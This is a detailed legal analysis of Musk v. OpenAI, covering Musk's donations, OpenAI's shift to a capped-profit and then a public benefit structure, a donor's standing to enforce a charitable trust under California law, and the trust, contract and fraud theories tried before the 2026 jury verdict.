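# Musk v. OpenAI: the charitable trust, contract and fraud claims, and a donor's standing to sue

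## The donations, the lawsuits and the claims

Musk v. OpenAI, formally *Musk v. Altman*, is a lawsuit over whether OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, broke the terms on which Elon Musk, one of its founders, gave it money. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and Musk gave it about $38 million. It later moved its staff and technology into a profit-making subsidiary, in which Microsoft agreed to invest more than $13 billion. Musk sued in 2024, arguing that his gifts bound OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and to share its technology openly. OpenAI replied that he had attached no such terms, and that Musk, who by then owned a rival company, wanted to slow OpenAI down. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the verdict, so the trial ended without a decision on whether OpenAI owed Musk any duty or broke one.

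### What Musk gave

The best record of the gifts is Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (on FindLaw), issued on 15 January 2026 after the two sides had exchanged documents and questioned witnesses under oath. She put the total at about $38 million. Musk gave $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017, and $12.7 million for the rent on OpenAI's offices between September 2016 and 14 September 2020, the date of his last payment. The quarterly gifts stopped in 2017, while the founders were arguing over control and funding, but he kept giving money for the rent, including just under $10 million after he resigned from OpenAI's board in February 2018.

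That made Musk one of OpenAI's largest donors. In the motion that led to the January ruling, OpenAI (2025) reported about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020. If that total includes the rent, Musk supplied a little under 30 percent of it. He also gave four Tesla cars, which went as bonuses to four employees he had chosen, and he counted his time, advice, reputation and contacts among his contributions.

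Musk gave none of the cash to OpenAI directly. OpenAI at first had no federal tax exemption as a charity, so it told him to pay through its fiscal sponsor, YC.org. A fiscal sponsor is an exempt organisation that accepts deductible gifts for a project that cannot yet accept them itself. Once OpenAI had the exemption, Musk switched to donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor takes a tax deduction on paying in, the charity then owns the money, and the donor may only advise where it should go. All three organisations warned Musk in their agreements that he was giving up control, but neither side could identify a time when any of them failed to pass his money on to OpenAI as directed. Because the money went through these organisations, OpenAI could still argue that Musk was not legally its donor.

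Some sources give higher totals for Musk's gifts. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California referred to "undisputed $44+ million donations" in its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) attributed a figure of about $45 million to Musk's lawyer in *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*. Both figures predate discovery, when each side must hand over its records. The $38 million figure is based on evidence that came out afterwards, and Musk testified to roughly that amount, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

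Neither of the judge's orders itemises the missing $6 or $7 million. Rent cannot account for it, since the lower figure already includes rent and covers two more years than the lawyer's, which stopped at 2018. The higher figure was most likely an early estimate from Musk's side that went uncorrected until the lawyers had to add up the payments. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit as jury unanimously rules his claims were filed* still used $44 million after the verdict. The much larger figure of $1 billion, which OpenAI announced at its launch, was the amount its donors had pledged. Musk also wrote on X in 2023 that he had given $100 million, as Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported during the trial.

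Whatever the exact sum, Musk gave it without a contract or a deed of gift. In March 2025 the judge found that no document except emails set terms for the money. O'Brien and Ortutay reported that at a hearing the month before, she had asked Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, why. Toberoff answered that Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and later its chief executive, had been very close at the time. She said, "That is just a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake".

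### How OpenAI changed form

Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation under Delaware law, with its headquarters in California. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. It may earn money and own profitable businesses, but nobody may take the surplus for themselves, and it must use its assets for the purposes in its founding certificate. OpenAI's certificate committed it to funding research, development and distribution of AI technology. It also stated that the technology would benefit the public, that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" (publish it for anyone to use and change), and that OpenAI was not "organized for the private gain of any person". In April 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate, replacing the promise to seek to open-source the technology with one to seek to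 "distribute it for the public benefit when applicable".

By 2017 the founders had concluded that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would need far more money than donors would give. They disagreed about how to raise it. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, while the other three leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. The emails and private notes from those months later became the main evidence about what anyone had promised. Musk left the board in February 2018. Microsoft and other backers were willing to put in billions only as an investment with a return (Fortune, 2025), and a nonprofit has no shares to sell them.

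On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced a subsidiary named OpenAI LP. It was a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. A witness testifying on OpenAI's behalf put the limit "north of $250 billion". OpenAI then moved all its employees and substantially all the intellectual property that the nonprofit had developed into the for-profit side. The January 2026 order treats these transfers as undisputed, though the two sides disagreed about how much of this OpenAI had told Musk.

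Microsoft then invested in three large steps:

- In July 2019 it agreed to put in $1 billion, with rights to profits of up to $20 billion.
- In March 2021 it added $2 billion, with rights to a further $12 billion.
- In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, it agreed to invest $10 billion through a successor company, OpenAI Global, LLC. Its rights under that deal started at $60 billion and were to grow by 20 percent a year from January 2025.

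Each investment came with a new or amended joint development agreement, under which Microsoft built supercomputers for OpenAI and received rights to its technology. The first agreement gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to sell one OpenAI model for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. In Musk's case, this clause is at least as awkward for OpenAI as Microsoft's money, because Musk said openness was one of the two terms he had attached to his gifts.

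In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised again. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, an ordinary share-issuing company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. The Next Web put the nonprofit's stake at about 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27 percent, and reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had obtained safety conditions in return for his approval. The nonprofit that took Musk's money still exists, but his complaint was that OpenAI had "effectively" turned itself into a closed, for-profit business by moving nearly everything of value out of the charity.

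### Trusts, settlors and restricted gifts

Musk's main claim relied on the concept of a charitable trust. A trust arises when one person, the settlor, hands over property to another, the trustee, who takes on a duty to use it for someone else's good. In a charitable trust, the trustee must use the property for a charitable purpose, such as medical research or the relief of poverty, and may not drop that purpose at will. California courts look for a settlor who showed an intention to create a trust, property for the trust to cover, and a charitable purpose. Musk argued that he was the settlor, his $38 million was the property, and the purpose was the development of AI by an organisation that stayed nonprofit and open source.

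A gift to a charity does not usually make the donor a settlor. The California Supreme Court held in *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953) that a corporation organised solely for charity holds everything it owns in a kind of charitable trust, on the terms of its own articles. A donor to a charitable hospital can therefore expect it to spend the money on the purposes in its articles, but the hospital would have that duty whoever had given the money.

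In a restricted gift, the donor names a use narrower than the charity's whole mission. The third Restatement of Trusts is an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers. By its definition, an outright gift to a charitable institution for its general purposes creates no trust, but a gift to the same institution "to support medical research" does. A donor can also make a conditional gift, which the recipient forfeits if it breaks the condition. California courts prefer to read a gift as a trust unless the donor has clearly spelled out such a forfeiture, and Musk did not claim that his money should come back to him.

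Musk's gifts are hard to classify as general or restricted because the terms he relied on, nonprofit status and open source, were close to what OpenAI had already promised everyone in its certificate. OpenAI argued from this that the gifts were general, and pointed out that it had reported no restricted donations of this kind in its tax filings and audited accounts. Musk said that he had made those two features terms of his own giving. There could be a trust for him to enforce only if he was right, and he still had to show that the law let a settlor, and not only the attorney general, sue to enforce it. Gonzalez Rogers ruled in January 2026 that a settlor could sue.

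### From 26 claims to three

Musk first sued in state court in San Francisco on 29 February 2024, mainly for breach of contract. The defendants filed a demurrer, an objection that a complaint states no valid legal claim even if every fact it alleges is true. Musk withdrew the suit on 11 June 2024, the day before the hearing on the demurrer.

Musk filed a new, much broader complaint in federal court on 5 August 2024. On 14 November 2024 he amended it to add Microsoft, Reid Hoffman and Deannah Templeton as defendants. Hoffman and Templeton had both had roles at Microsoft and on OpenAI's board. Two plaintiffs joined him: his AI company, xAI, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who had also worked for Musk. The amended complaint also listed Bonta as a defendant, on the ground that he had not yet answered requests to join as a plaintiff. It contained 26 claims, ranging from broken promises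 to antitrust violations and racketeering.

Musk also asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's restructuring while the case ran. Gonzalez Rogers refused it on 4 March 2025. She called the question of whether a charitable trust existed a "toss-up", which was not enough for so drastic an order. But she thought the question mattered to the public, and she doubted that the full case could be ready for trial before 2027 or 2028, so she offered an early trial on the core claims, with the others on hold. On 4 April 2025 she split the case into two phases. The first covered the claims about Musk's gifts and the promises behind them. The second covered the claims between competitors, mainly antitrust, unfair competition and false advertising, and later included OpenAI's counterclaims that Musk had competed unfairly and interfered with its business.

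The number of phase-one claims then fell in stages. On 1 May 2025 the judge dismissed the racketeering claims but allowed Musk to plead them again, according to the summary in Midpage's *Musk v. Altman* (2025). Musk filed his second amended complaint on 22 May. By October, according to OpenAI's motion, she had dismissed thirteen theories at the pleading stage, including breach of an express contract and self-dealing. Ordered to choose between two of his remaining claims, Musk gave up implied contract on 9 October 2025 and kept unjust enrichment, a claim to recover a benefit that the defendant has unfairly kept.

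OpenAI moved eight days later for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge may grant only if no important fact is in real dispute. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's motion on all four remaining claims against it. She threw out two of the three phase-one claims against Microsoft, leaving only the allegation that it had knowingly helped OpenAI to break its duties. The two fraud claims against OpenAI were no longer in the case when the trial opened on 27 April 2026, and Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* confirms that only three claims were tried. The phase-two claims and the counterclaims were still unresolved when the verdict came.

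| Theory | Defendant | What it requires | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | An intention to create a trust, trust property and a charitable purpose, then a breach | Jury found it too late; judge dismissed it, May 2026 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | A benefit that the defendant unjustly kept at the claimant's expense | Jury found it too late; judge dismissed it, May 2026 |
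| Aiding and abetting a breach of duty | Microsoft | Actual knowledge of another's breach, and substantial help with it | Fell with the trust claim, May 2026 |
| Fraud | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | A knowingly false statement or promise meant to win reliance, justified reliance on it, and loss | Survived summary judgment; out of the case before trial |
| Constructive fraud | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | A relationship of trust, conduct or concealment in breach of it, reliance and loss | Survived summary judgment; out of the case before trial |
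| Express contract | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | An agreement in stated terms, its breach and loss | Judge dismissed it at the pleading stage, 2025 |
| Implied contract | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | An agreement shown by the parties' conduct, its breach and loss | Musk gave it up, October 2025 |
| Interference with contract | Microsoft | A valid contract, knowledge of it, and deliberate acts that led to its breach | Judge ended it in January 2026, after Musk gave up the contract claim beneath it |

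## Showing that a donor may sue

Before a court could consider whether OpenAI had broken a trust, Musk had to show that he had standing, the right to bring that claim. Donors to charity have usually lacked standing. In *The Legal Framework for Restricted Gifts*, the law professor Evelyn Brody (2004) described a "near-universal legal rule" that private parties cannot enforce the restrictions on a gift, even though those restrictions bind the charity. Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless held that Musk could sue, explaining her reasoning briefly in March 2025 and at length in January 2026. She went further than any California decision she cited.

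### Why the attorney general enforces charities

When a trustee misuses a private trust, the beneficiaries lose money and can sue. A charitable trust usually exists for people who can't be named in advance, such as a hospital's future patients, so the common law left enforcement to the attorney general as the public's representative. Donors had no role because they no longer owned what they had given. Judge Daniel Bress set out this reasoning in a separate opinion in *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), a case in the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Gonzalez Rogers's court. He wrote that misuse of donated property injures the community and not the donor in particular. He relied on *O'Hara v. Grand Lodge* (1931), in which the California Supreme Court held that a donor who has parted with his whole interest can go to court only as a relator, a private person who sues with the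 attorney general's permission.

The rule protects charities from disappointed donors, but it works only if the attorney general acts. *A Charitable Catch-22*, a law journal article on standing in California, contrasts the danger of "vexatious or harassing litigation from any minor donor" with the limits of the attorney general's office, which has too many duties and too little money to make charitable gifts a priority. An attorney general may also never learn what a charity's managers have done.

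### Holt and the "special interest" test

California's leading case on the subject is *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), and its facts resemble Musk's story. The college, a charitable corporation with more than $1.5 million in assets, had trained osteopaths since 1914. In 1961, according to the complaint, most of its trustees resolved to turn it into a conventional medical school. Three trustees sued the other 23 to stop them. The attorney general did not let the three sue as relators, meaning in the state's name, because he had concluded that the change would not harm the public interest.

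Justice Traynor, writing for the majority, let the three trustees sue. He held that the attorney general had the main responsibility for enforcement but not the only power, and that "a trustee or other person having a sufficient special interest" could also bring a case. The fear of harassing suits did not apply to trustees, who are few and responsible for looking after the charity. Traynor also thought that the attorney general had asked the wrong question, because a charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them and cannot defend a change of purpose merely by showing that the public will benefit. Justice McComb dissented, arguing that the legislature had given only the attorney general the power to sue.

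*Holt* is less helpful to donors than to trustees. Traynor mentioned the interest of donors who had directed how a charity should use their money, but Gonzalez Rogers acknowledged that this was dicta, a remark the court did not need for its decision. Traynor also repeated a line from *O'Hara* that only a trustee, a beneficiary or someone with a "reversionary interest", meaning a right to get the property back, could object to its use. Musk had disclaimed any such right. He could rely on *Holt* for the special-interest test, but he needed other authority to show that a donor met it.

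### The UCLA chair

Gonzalez Rogers found that authority in the California Court of Appeal's *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). In July 2000 the L.B. foundation gave $1 million for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA's medical school. The agreement both sides signed required the holder to be a tenured professor and trained cardiac surgeon active in research, and required UCLA to send the donor accounts every year. If UCLA broke the terms, the money would go to the University of California's medical school in San Francisco for the same purpose. The donor sued in 2003, alleging that UCLA had given the chair to an unqualified person even though the donor and the attorney general objected. UCLA answered that the gift was a charitable trust, which only the attorney general could enforce.

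The appeal court ruled for the donor, mainly because it read the agreement as a contract with a condition attached, not a trust, and a party to a contract can sue on it. The judges added that even if they had found the gift to be a trust, they would have let the donor sue, because the attorney general's power did not "in this type of case" shut out a donor who had created a trust.

In her January 2026 order, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the appeal court had rejected UCLA's argument for the second reason, but she left out that this reason was a fallback. The fallback still carries some weight, because the appeal judges stated at the start of their opinion that the donor had standing "in either event". But they were ruling on a signed agreement that named who would get the money if UCLA defaulted, and Musk had no comparable agreement.

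### The two Restatements

The American Law Institute had meanwhile changed its summary of the law. Section 391 of the second Restatement of Trusts, from 1959, allowed suits by the attorney general, a co-trustee or a person with a special interest, "but not by persons who have no special interest or by the settlor". Section 94 of the third Restatement, from 2012, allows a suit "by a settlor, or by another person who has a special interest". According to a comment on the new section, a settlor has a special interest in the trust's purpose simply by being its settlor. The Institute said it made the change to honour the reasonable expectations of donors and to improve enforcement.

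California also has a statute on the question, section 5142 of its Corporations Code, which covers breaches of trust involving nonprofit public benefit corporations. The three texts treat a settlor differently:

| Who wants to sue | Second Restatement, § 391 | Third Restatement, § 94 | Corporations Code, § 5142 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Yes | Yes | Yes, and so may a relator |
| People who run the charity | A co-trustee | A co-trustee or successor trustee | An officer or director |
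| Settlor | No, not merely as settlor | Yes | Only with a reversionary, contractual or property interest |
| Someone else with a stake | With a special interest | With a special interest | Only with a reversionary, contractual or property interest |

In a footnote to her March 2025 order, Gonzalez Rogers noted the difference between the Restatements and found Musk's standing sufficient "as a settlor given the modern trend in that direction". She limited that finding to the motion before her. When OpenAI raised the point later, she again found that Musk had standing as a settlor. She reasoned that *Holt* had brought the second Restatement into California law, and that California courts now consult the third as its replacement. She also reasoned that the state's Probate Code adopts the common law of trusts, which judges may develop as conditions change.

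The judge held that Musk also had standing through a special interest, because he was the settlor, he had kept a right to advise, and there was some evidence that he had attached conditions to his gifts. Only the conditions could give him a separate stake in what OpenAI did, and the parties disagreed about whether he had set any. His being the settlor was already her first ground for standing. His right to advise came from agreements with the intermediaries that handled his money, so it was a right to advise them. The Restatement comment she cited concerns a power to advise the trustee, which on Musk's account was OpenAI.

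### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI argued that the third Restatement was not California law. A federal court applying state law must follow the state's highest court and may not predict how that court will change the law. The Restatement's commentary calls settlor standing "a departure" from traditional doctrine, and OpenAI said no California case had endorsed it. The judge answered that California courts do not adopt a Restatement provision by provision. She cited four decisions in which they had looked to the third Restatement, including *Autonomous Region of Narcotics Anonymous* (2022), where the Court of Appeal used the updated section on who may enforce a charitable trust.

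Her answer shows that California judges take the third Restatement seriously, but not that they have accepted this part of it. As OpenAI pointed out, *Autonomous Region* was about people who might benefit from a trust, not about a settlor. *O'Hara*, which the California Supreme Court quoted with approval in *Holt*, and *Patton v. Sherwood* (2007) both weigh against her answer. The Court of Appeal decided *Patton* two years after the UCLA case and called it "well established" that a settlor with no reversionary interest cannot enforce a charitable trust without the attorney general. OpenAI cited *Patton* in its motion, but her order does not discuss it. A California appeal court might well agree with her about where the law is going, but in January 2026 the older authorities were still in place.

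OpenAI also argued that the UCLA case doesn't help a donor who lacks a contract like the one in that case, under which the money would revert to the donor if UCLA defaulted. Gonzalez Rogers replied that OpenAI had misread the agreement. The money was to go to another University of California medical school and never back to the donor, so the donor had no reversionary interest in the ordinary sense. She read the agreement correctly, and her reading weakens the claim that only a donor who can recover the gift may sue. But the UCLA donor had still bargained in writing for a penalty, so OpenAI can still distinguish the case from one in which the donor has no such contract.

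OpenAI's remaining objection was that it is incorporated in Delaware. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs a corporation's relations with its own directors and members, so that it does not face different rules in each state. OpenAI argued that section 5142 followed this principle. The Corporations Code defines the "corporation" in that section as one organised under California's nonprofit law, with exceptions that OpenAI said did not apply, and it deals with out-of-state corporations in a separate chapter. OpenAI added that no court had ever applied section 5142 to an out-of-state corporation.

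The judge held that the doctrine gives way when another state has a closer connection to the dispute. OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, had its headquarters there, and had allegedly broken its duties there. This is a reasonable basis for applying California law, but it doesn't address the wording of the Code. A California court could apply California law to OpenAI and still find that this section covers only California corporations.

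Musk also did not easily fit section 5142's list of people who may sue. He was no longer a director, he claimed no right to get his money back, and he had dropped his contract claim. Gonzalez Rogers relied on Musk's special interest and an "arguable quasi-contractual interest", but neither phrase is in the statute. That may not matter if the common law gives him standing anyway. But the defendants in the *Pinkert* litigation argued that the legislature, by writing a list, had prevented the common law from adding to it, and the trial judge did not need to decide whether they were right.

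### Money that passed through a fund

Legally, Musk gave the money to Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org, not to OpenAI as assumed so far. They owned it when it went to OpenAI, and his tax deduction depended on the money becoming theirs.

OpenAI concluded from this that any settlor must be whoever owned the money when it reached OpenAI, which meant the intermediaries. It also concluded that Musk did not meet the requirements of Article III of the US Constitution, which lets people sue in federal court only if they have suffered a concrete injury of their own. OpenAI argued that Musk had given up the money in return for a tax deduction, so whatever happened to it afterwards could not injure him. It added that no court had ever let a donor to such a fund sue the charity that later received the grant. OpenAI also argued that Musk could not rely on his other contributions, because it had used the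 Teslas as he wished, and time and advice are not property that a trust can hold.

*Pinkert* was OpenAI's main authority. Philip Pinkert opened a donor-advised fund at Schwab Charitable in 2007. He later sued, alleging that the charity overpaid its affiliate Charles Schwab & Co. for brokerage and other services, leaving less in his account for charitable giving. The Ninth Circuit found no injury. Pinkert could advise on the money but had no right to direct it, and he did not allege that the charity had refused to listen. He had also agreed to the fees when he gave. He also claimed harm to his reputation and his ability to express his values, but the court found that he had not alleged any actual or imminent harm of either kind. The court did not decide whether he could have sued under California law.

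The trial judge in that case, Laurel Beeler, had gone further than the Ninth Circuit did. Her ruling, reprinted in Tax Notes as *Donor Lacks Standing to Sue Over Management of Donor-Advised Fund* (2021), held that Pinkert lacked standing because he had given up title and control in exchange for a deduction, and that he also lacked standing under California law. The January 2026 order attributes her sentence about title and control to the Ninth Circuit, which makes the appeal decision look broader than it was.

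Gonzalez Rogers distinguished *Pinkert* on three grounds:

- Musk was suing the charity that received the money for ignoring the terms of his gift, while Pinkert had sued the fund over its fees.
- Musk relied on a right that he had kept and used, the right to advise the fund to give to OpenAI.
- Beeler had set the UCLA case apart because it involved a restricted gift, and Musk said that his gifts were restricted too.

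She added that a ruling for OpenAI would put a large number of charitable trusts beyond enforcement.

The distinction holds to the extent that *Pinkert* did not require her to dismiss the claim, because the Ninth Circuit decided a dispute about fees between a donor and his fund and left other disputes undecided. But her reasons do not establish that Musk was injured. Because he is suing the recipient rather than the funds, he is a step further from the money than Pinkert was. OpenAI cannot have harmed his right to advise the funds, because they did everything he advised. Bress had also anticipated an argument like Musk's. He wrote that a very large donor might get a seat on a charity's board, but that such informal influence was no reason to abandon the old rule.

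The remaining issue is the restriction. The UCLA donor gave directly to UCLA, with no fund in between, so Beeler was not considering a case like Musk's when she mentioned it. Musk could not put conditions on what he paid into the funds, and OpenAI found no evidence that the funds had put any on what they paid out. His claim works only if the terms arose from his direct dealings with OpenAI, which knew whose money it was getting and had told him to route the early gifts through YC.org. On those facts, a court could reasonably treat the intermediaries as conduits. Gonzalez Rogers did so in effect when she held that using an intermediary did not deprive Musk of standing, but she did not separately answer the argument that the funds were the settlors. Whether Musk had set any terms was a question for trial.

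### What the attorneys general did

Musk had also tried the traditional route. According to OpenAI, he applied for relator status and did not get it.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California examined OpenAI's restructuring. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In the final version the nonprofit kept control of the new public benefit corporation, a term recorded in the California Attorney General's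 *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Rob Bonta and OpenAI concluded on 27 October 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day.

Both offices obtained commitments in return for not opposing the deal. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* lists those that Jennings secured. Only the nonprofit can appoint and remove the new company's directors. The company must share the nonprofit's mission and put safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests. The nonprofit keeps access to OpenAI's research and intellectual property, and Jennings gets advance notice of major changes in governance.

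These agreements leave less for a donor's suit to add, because public officials had already reviewed the restructuring and won changes to it. But they do not settle Musk's claim. The two offices reviewed the 2025 recapitalisation, while he complained of transfers that began in 2019 and of terms specific to his own gifts. If *Holt* is a guide, an attorney general's view that a change serves the public also does not decide whether the change breaches a trust.

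### Should donors be able to sue?

A New York court faced much the same conflict in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001), which Brody discusses. R. Brinkley Smithers had given the hospital $10 million, which it spent on a residential rehabilitation centre. The hospital later put the gift to a new use, and the state's attorney general approved an alternative arrangement. Smithers's widow sued on behalf of his estate, and a divided court let her. The majority thought that donors and the attorney general had "distinct but related interests" and should both be able to enforce a gift. The dissenting judge objected that an estate with no remaining interest in the money could now obstruct the attorney general.

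By Brody's account, Ronald Chester argued in a 2003 article that donors, but not their heirs, should be able to sue where the gift amounts to a contract, and only to have the charity use the gift as agreed or restore what it misused. Musk fits this poorly because he gave up his contract claims. Iris Goodwin, whom OpenAI quoted, found in 2005 that nearly all modern American authorities deny a donor standing to enforce a restricted gift unless the gift document expressly reserves a right to take the gift back. *A Charitable Catch-22* is closer to Gonzalez Rogers's view and describes the UCLA case as what "appears to be the beginning of a change in California law".

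Brody herself warns that memories of what a charity promised can "become self-serving", and that a donor who sues years later may have motives other than the original charitable ones. Both warnings apply to Musk, who had no gift agreement and owned a competitor by the time he sued. But letting him sue also helps with the problem of information that worried the court in *Holt*. Musk was present when the founders argued about OpenAI's future, and he could afford to litigate. His lawsuit uncovered private notes and emails that bear directly on whether OpenAI kept its word. Few donors could do that, which supports letting large donors sue but also suggests that the rule will mostly serve the rich.

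For now, California donors cannot count on the ruling. A federal trial judge's decision binds no other court, not even another judge in the same district, and California's courts have final authority over California trust law. In *Horiike v. Humane Society* (2016) and *Jimirro v. Paley Center for Media* (2025), federal judges in the district that includes Los Angeles had already held that the UCLA case does not let a donor without a reversionary interest enforce a charitable trust. A donor with Musk's facts could therefore lose in that district on standing alone.

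## Proving a trust, a contract or a fraud

Even with standing, Musk had to prove that his gifts created a trust, that he had a contract, or that the founders lied to him. All three theories relied on much the same evidence: a few emails, the founders' testimony and one founder's private notes.

### What makes a gift a trust

A charitable trust needs property, a charitable purpose and an intention to create the trust. Musk's cash was property, and nobody disputed that he gave it for charity, according to Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans*. The remaining element was intention, which depended on whether he had given the money for a specific purpose or for general support.

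Musk's evidence was mainly emails, which Gonzalez Rogers listed in her March 2025 order. In June 2015 Altman described a plan for a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." When Brockman set out OpenAI's altruistic aims in March 2016, Musk answered, "Sounds good." A month later Musk wrote that the founders had created OpenAI to keep AI's power "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person".

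These emails show what the founders wanted OpenAI to be, but none of them made Musk's donations conditional on it. The first email to do so is from 20 September 2017, when Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit. According to OpenAI, he had already stopped his quarterly donations by then. That email could set a condition only on what he gave later, which was mostly rent.

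### From "toss-up" to jury question

To get an injunction in March 2025, Musk had to show that he would probably win. Gonzalez Rogers called the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence the founders had sought his money on these terms. But she also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself, and she concluded that whether a trust existed was a toss-up.

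The rest of her analysis mostly favoured him. If there was a trust, she wrote, preventing a breach would serve the public, and using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion would do irreparable harm. She added that Musk's own $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets that February undermined his claim of such harm. Fortune took the order as a strong hint that she would block the conversion if she found a trust. NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025) quoted the law professor Joseph Grundfest, who took her to be saying "that there might well be a charitable trust". That is a fair reading, but the question was a toss-up, so it was equally possible that there was no trust.

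In January 2026 Musk faced an easier test. To avoid summary judgment, he needed only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in his favour. OpenAI argued that his terms merely repeated its certificate, and cited *Derblom v. Archdiocese of Hartford* (2023), a Connecticut decision that every charitable gift carries a duty to follow the charity's stated purposes. The tax authorities' instructions likewise define a donor's restriction as something more specific than the purposes in a charity's articles. OpenAI reported no such restrictions in its tax filings, which Musk could see and did not challenge.

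Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor can create a trust without adding anything to a charity's existing mission. She relied on the third Restatement's example of a gift to a hospital or university for medical research, which creates a trust even though research is already part of the institution's work. In her view, a condition that OpenAI remain nonprofit and open-source would likewise create a trust, even though OpenAI was already both. She found a factual dispute over whether Musk had attached that condition, citing his own testimony as evidence that he had.

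The comparison is weaker than she made it sound. A hospital also treats patients and trains doctors, so a gift for research limits how it may spend the money. Musk's conditions required the whole organisation to keep its existing character, rather than limiting his money to some of its activities. A closer comparison would be a gift to a research hospital on condition that it stay a nonprofit research hospital, which the Restatement example does not cover.

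### The instruction to the jury

In May 2026, the judge illustrated a specific purpose for the jury with the example of "a gift to a hospital to support medical research on a particular disease", Piedmont Exedra reported.

The two rulings are compatible as statements of law. Both distinguish specific from general purposes, and an example does not set the minimum for a trust. In January the judge was also deciding only whether a jury could find for Musk, not whether it should. In her January example, a donor could create a trust by naming a broad activity at the centre of the institution's work. But a juror guided by the May example, with its words "on a particular disease", would look for something narrower, and might well decide that developing AI openly and without private profit was simply OpenAI's general purpose. Defence lawyers told jurors at trial that the gifts were not specific enough,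 according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

The certificate committed OpenAI only to "seek to" open-source its technology "when applicable", and OpenAI could amend it, as it did in 2020. Musk could therefore argue that a donor who insisted on openness without those qualifications asked for more than the certificate promised. But the emails contain no such demand, and the purpose he described at trial, developing AI safely on an open-source basis for humanity and not for anyone's enrichment, was again close to the certificate's.

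Because so little was in writing, each side attacked the other's main witness. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said in closing arguments that the defendants could not win if jurors did not trust Altman. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, replied that no document and no other witness corroborated Musk. Eddy's argument was stronger because Musk had the burden of proof, so jurors could distrust Altman entirely and still find that Musk had not proved the terms he claimed.

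Musk would also have had to prove a breach. He relied on OpenAI's 2023 deal with Microsoft, which gave Microsoft more of OpenAI's technology and profits. Piedmont Exedra reported that he also pointed to Brockman's $30 billion stake, Sutskever's $7 billion stake, and OpenAI's deals with companies in which Altman and Brockman had invested heavily. OpenAI answered that its nonprofit was now worth about $200 billion and was one of the best-funded charities in the world. This is a good response to the accusation that the founders looted the charity, but it doesn't address a claim that Musk gave for open-source research, because a richer charity can still keep its technology closed.

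### The Founding Agreement

Musk first presented the founders' understanding as a contract, the "Founding Agreement". In his complaint, he said he had contributed on the condition that OpenAI would "be and remain a nonprofit devoted to openly sharing its technology". Nobody had signed such an agreement. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the express contract claim in 2025 but let him pursue an implied contract claim based on the parties' conduct. OpenAI said he offered "no facts, only evasion" when its lawyers questioned him under oath about the contract.

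In October 2025 Musk dropped his implied contract claim and kept his unjust enrichment claim. California courts treat unjust enrichment as a quasi-contract claim. When someone obtains a benefit by mistake, fraud, coercion or request, the law imposes an obligation as if the parties had agreed to it. Musk no longer had to prove a binding contract, but what the founders had agreed still mattered, because Gonzalez Rogers described the claim as resting on an implied agreement whose terms OpenAI had failed to follow.

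OpenAI argued that Musk could not sue for fraud and unjust enrichment over the same conduct. The judge answered that the two claims rested on different facts, the fraud claim on the founders' statements and the unjust enrichment claim on the implied agreement.

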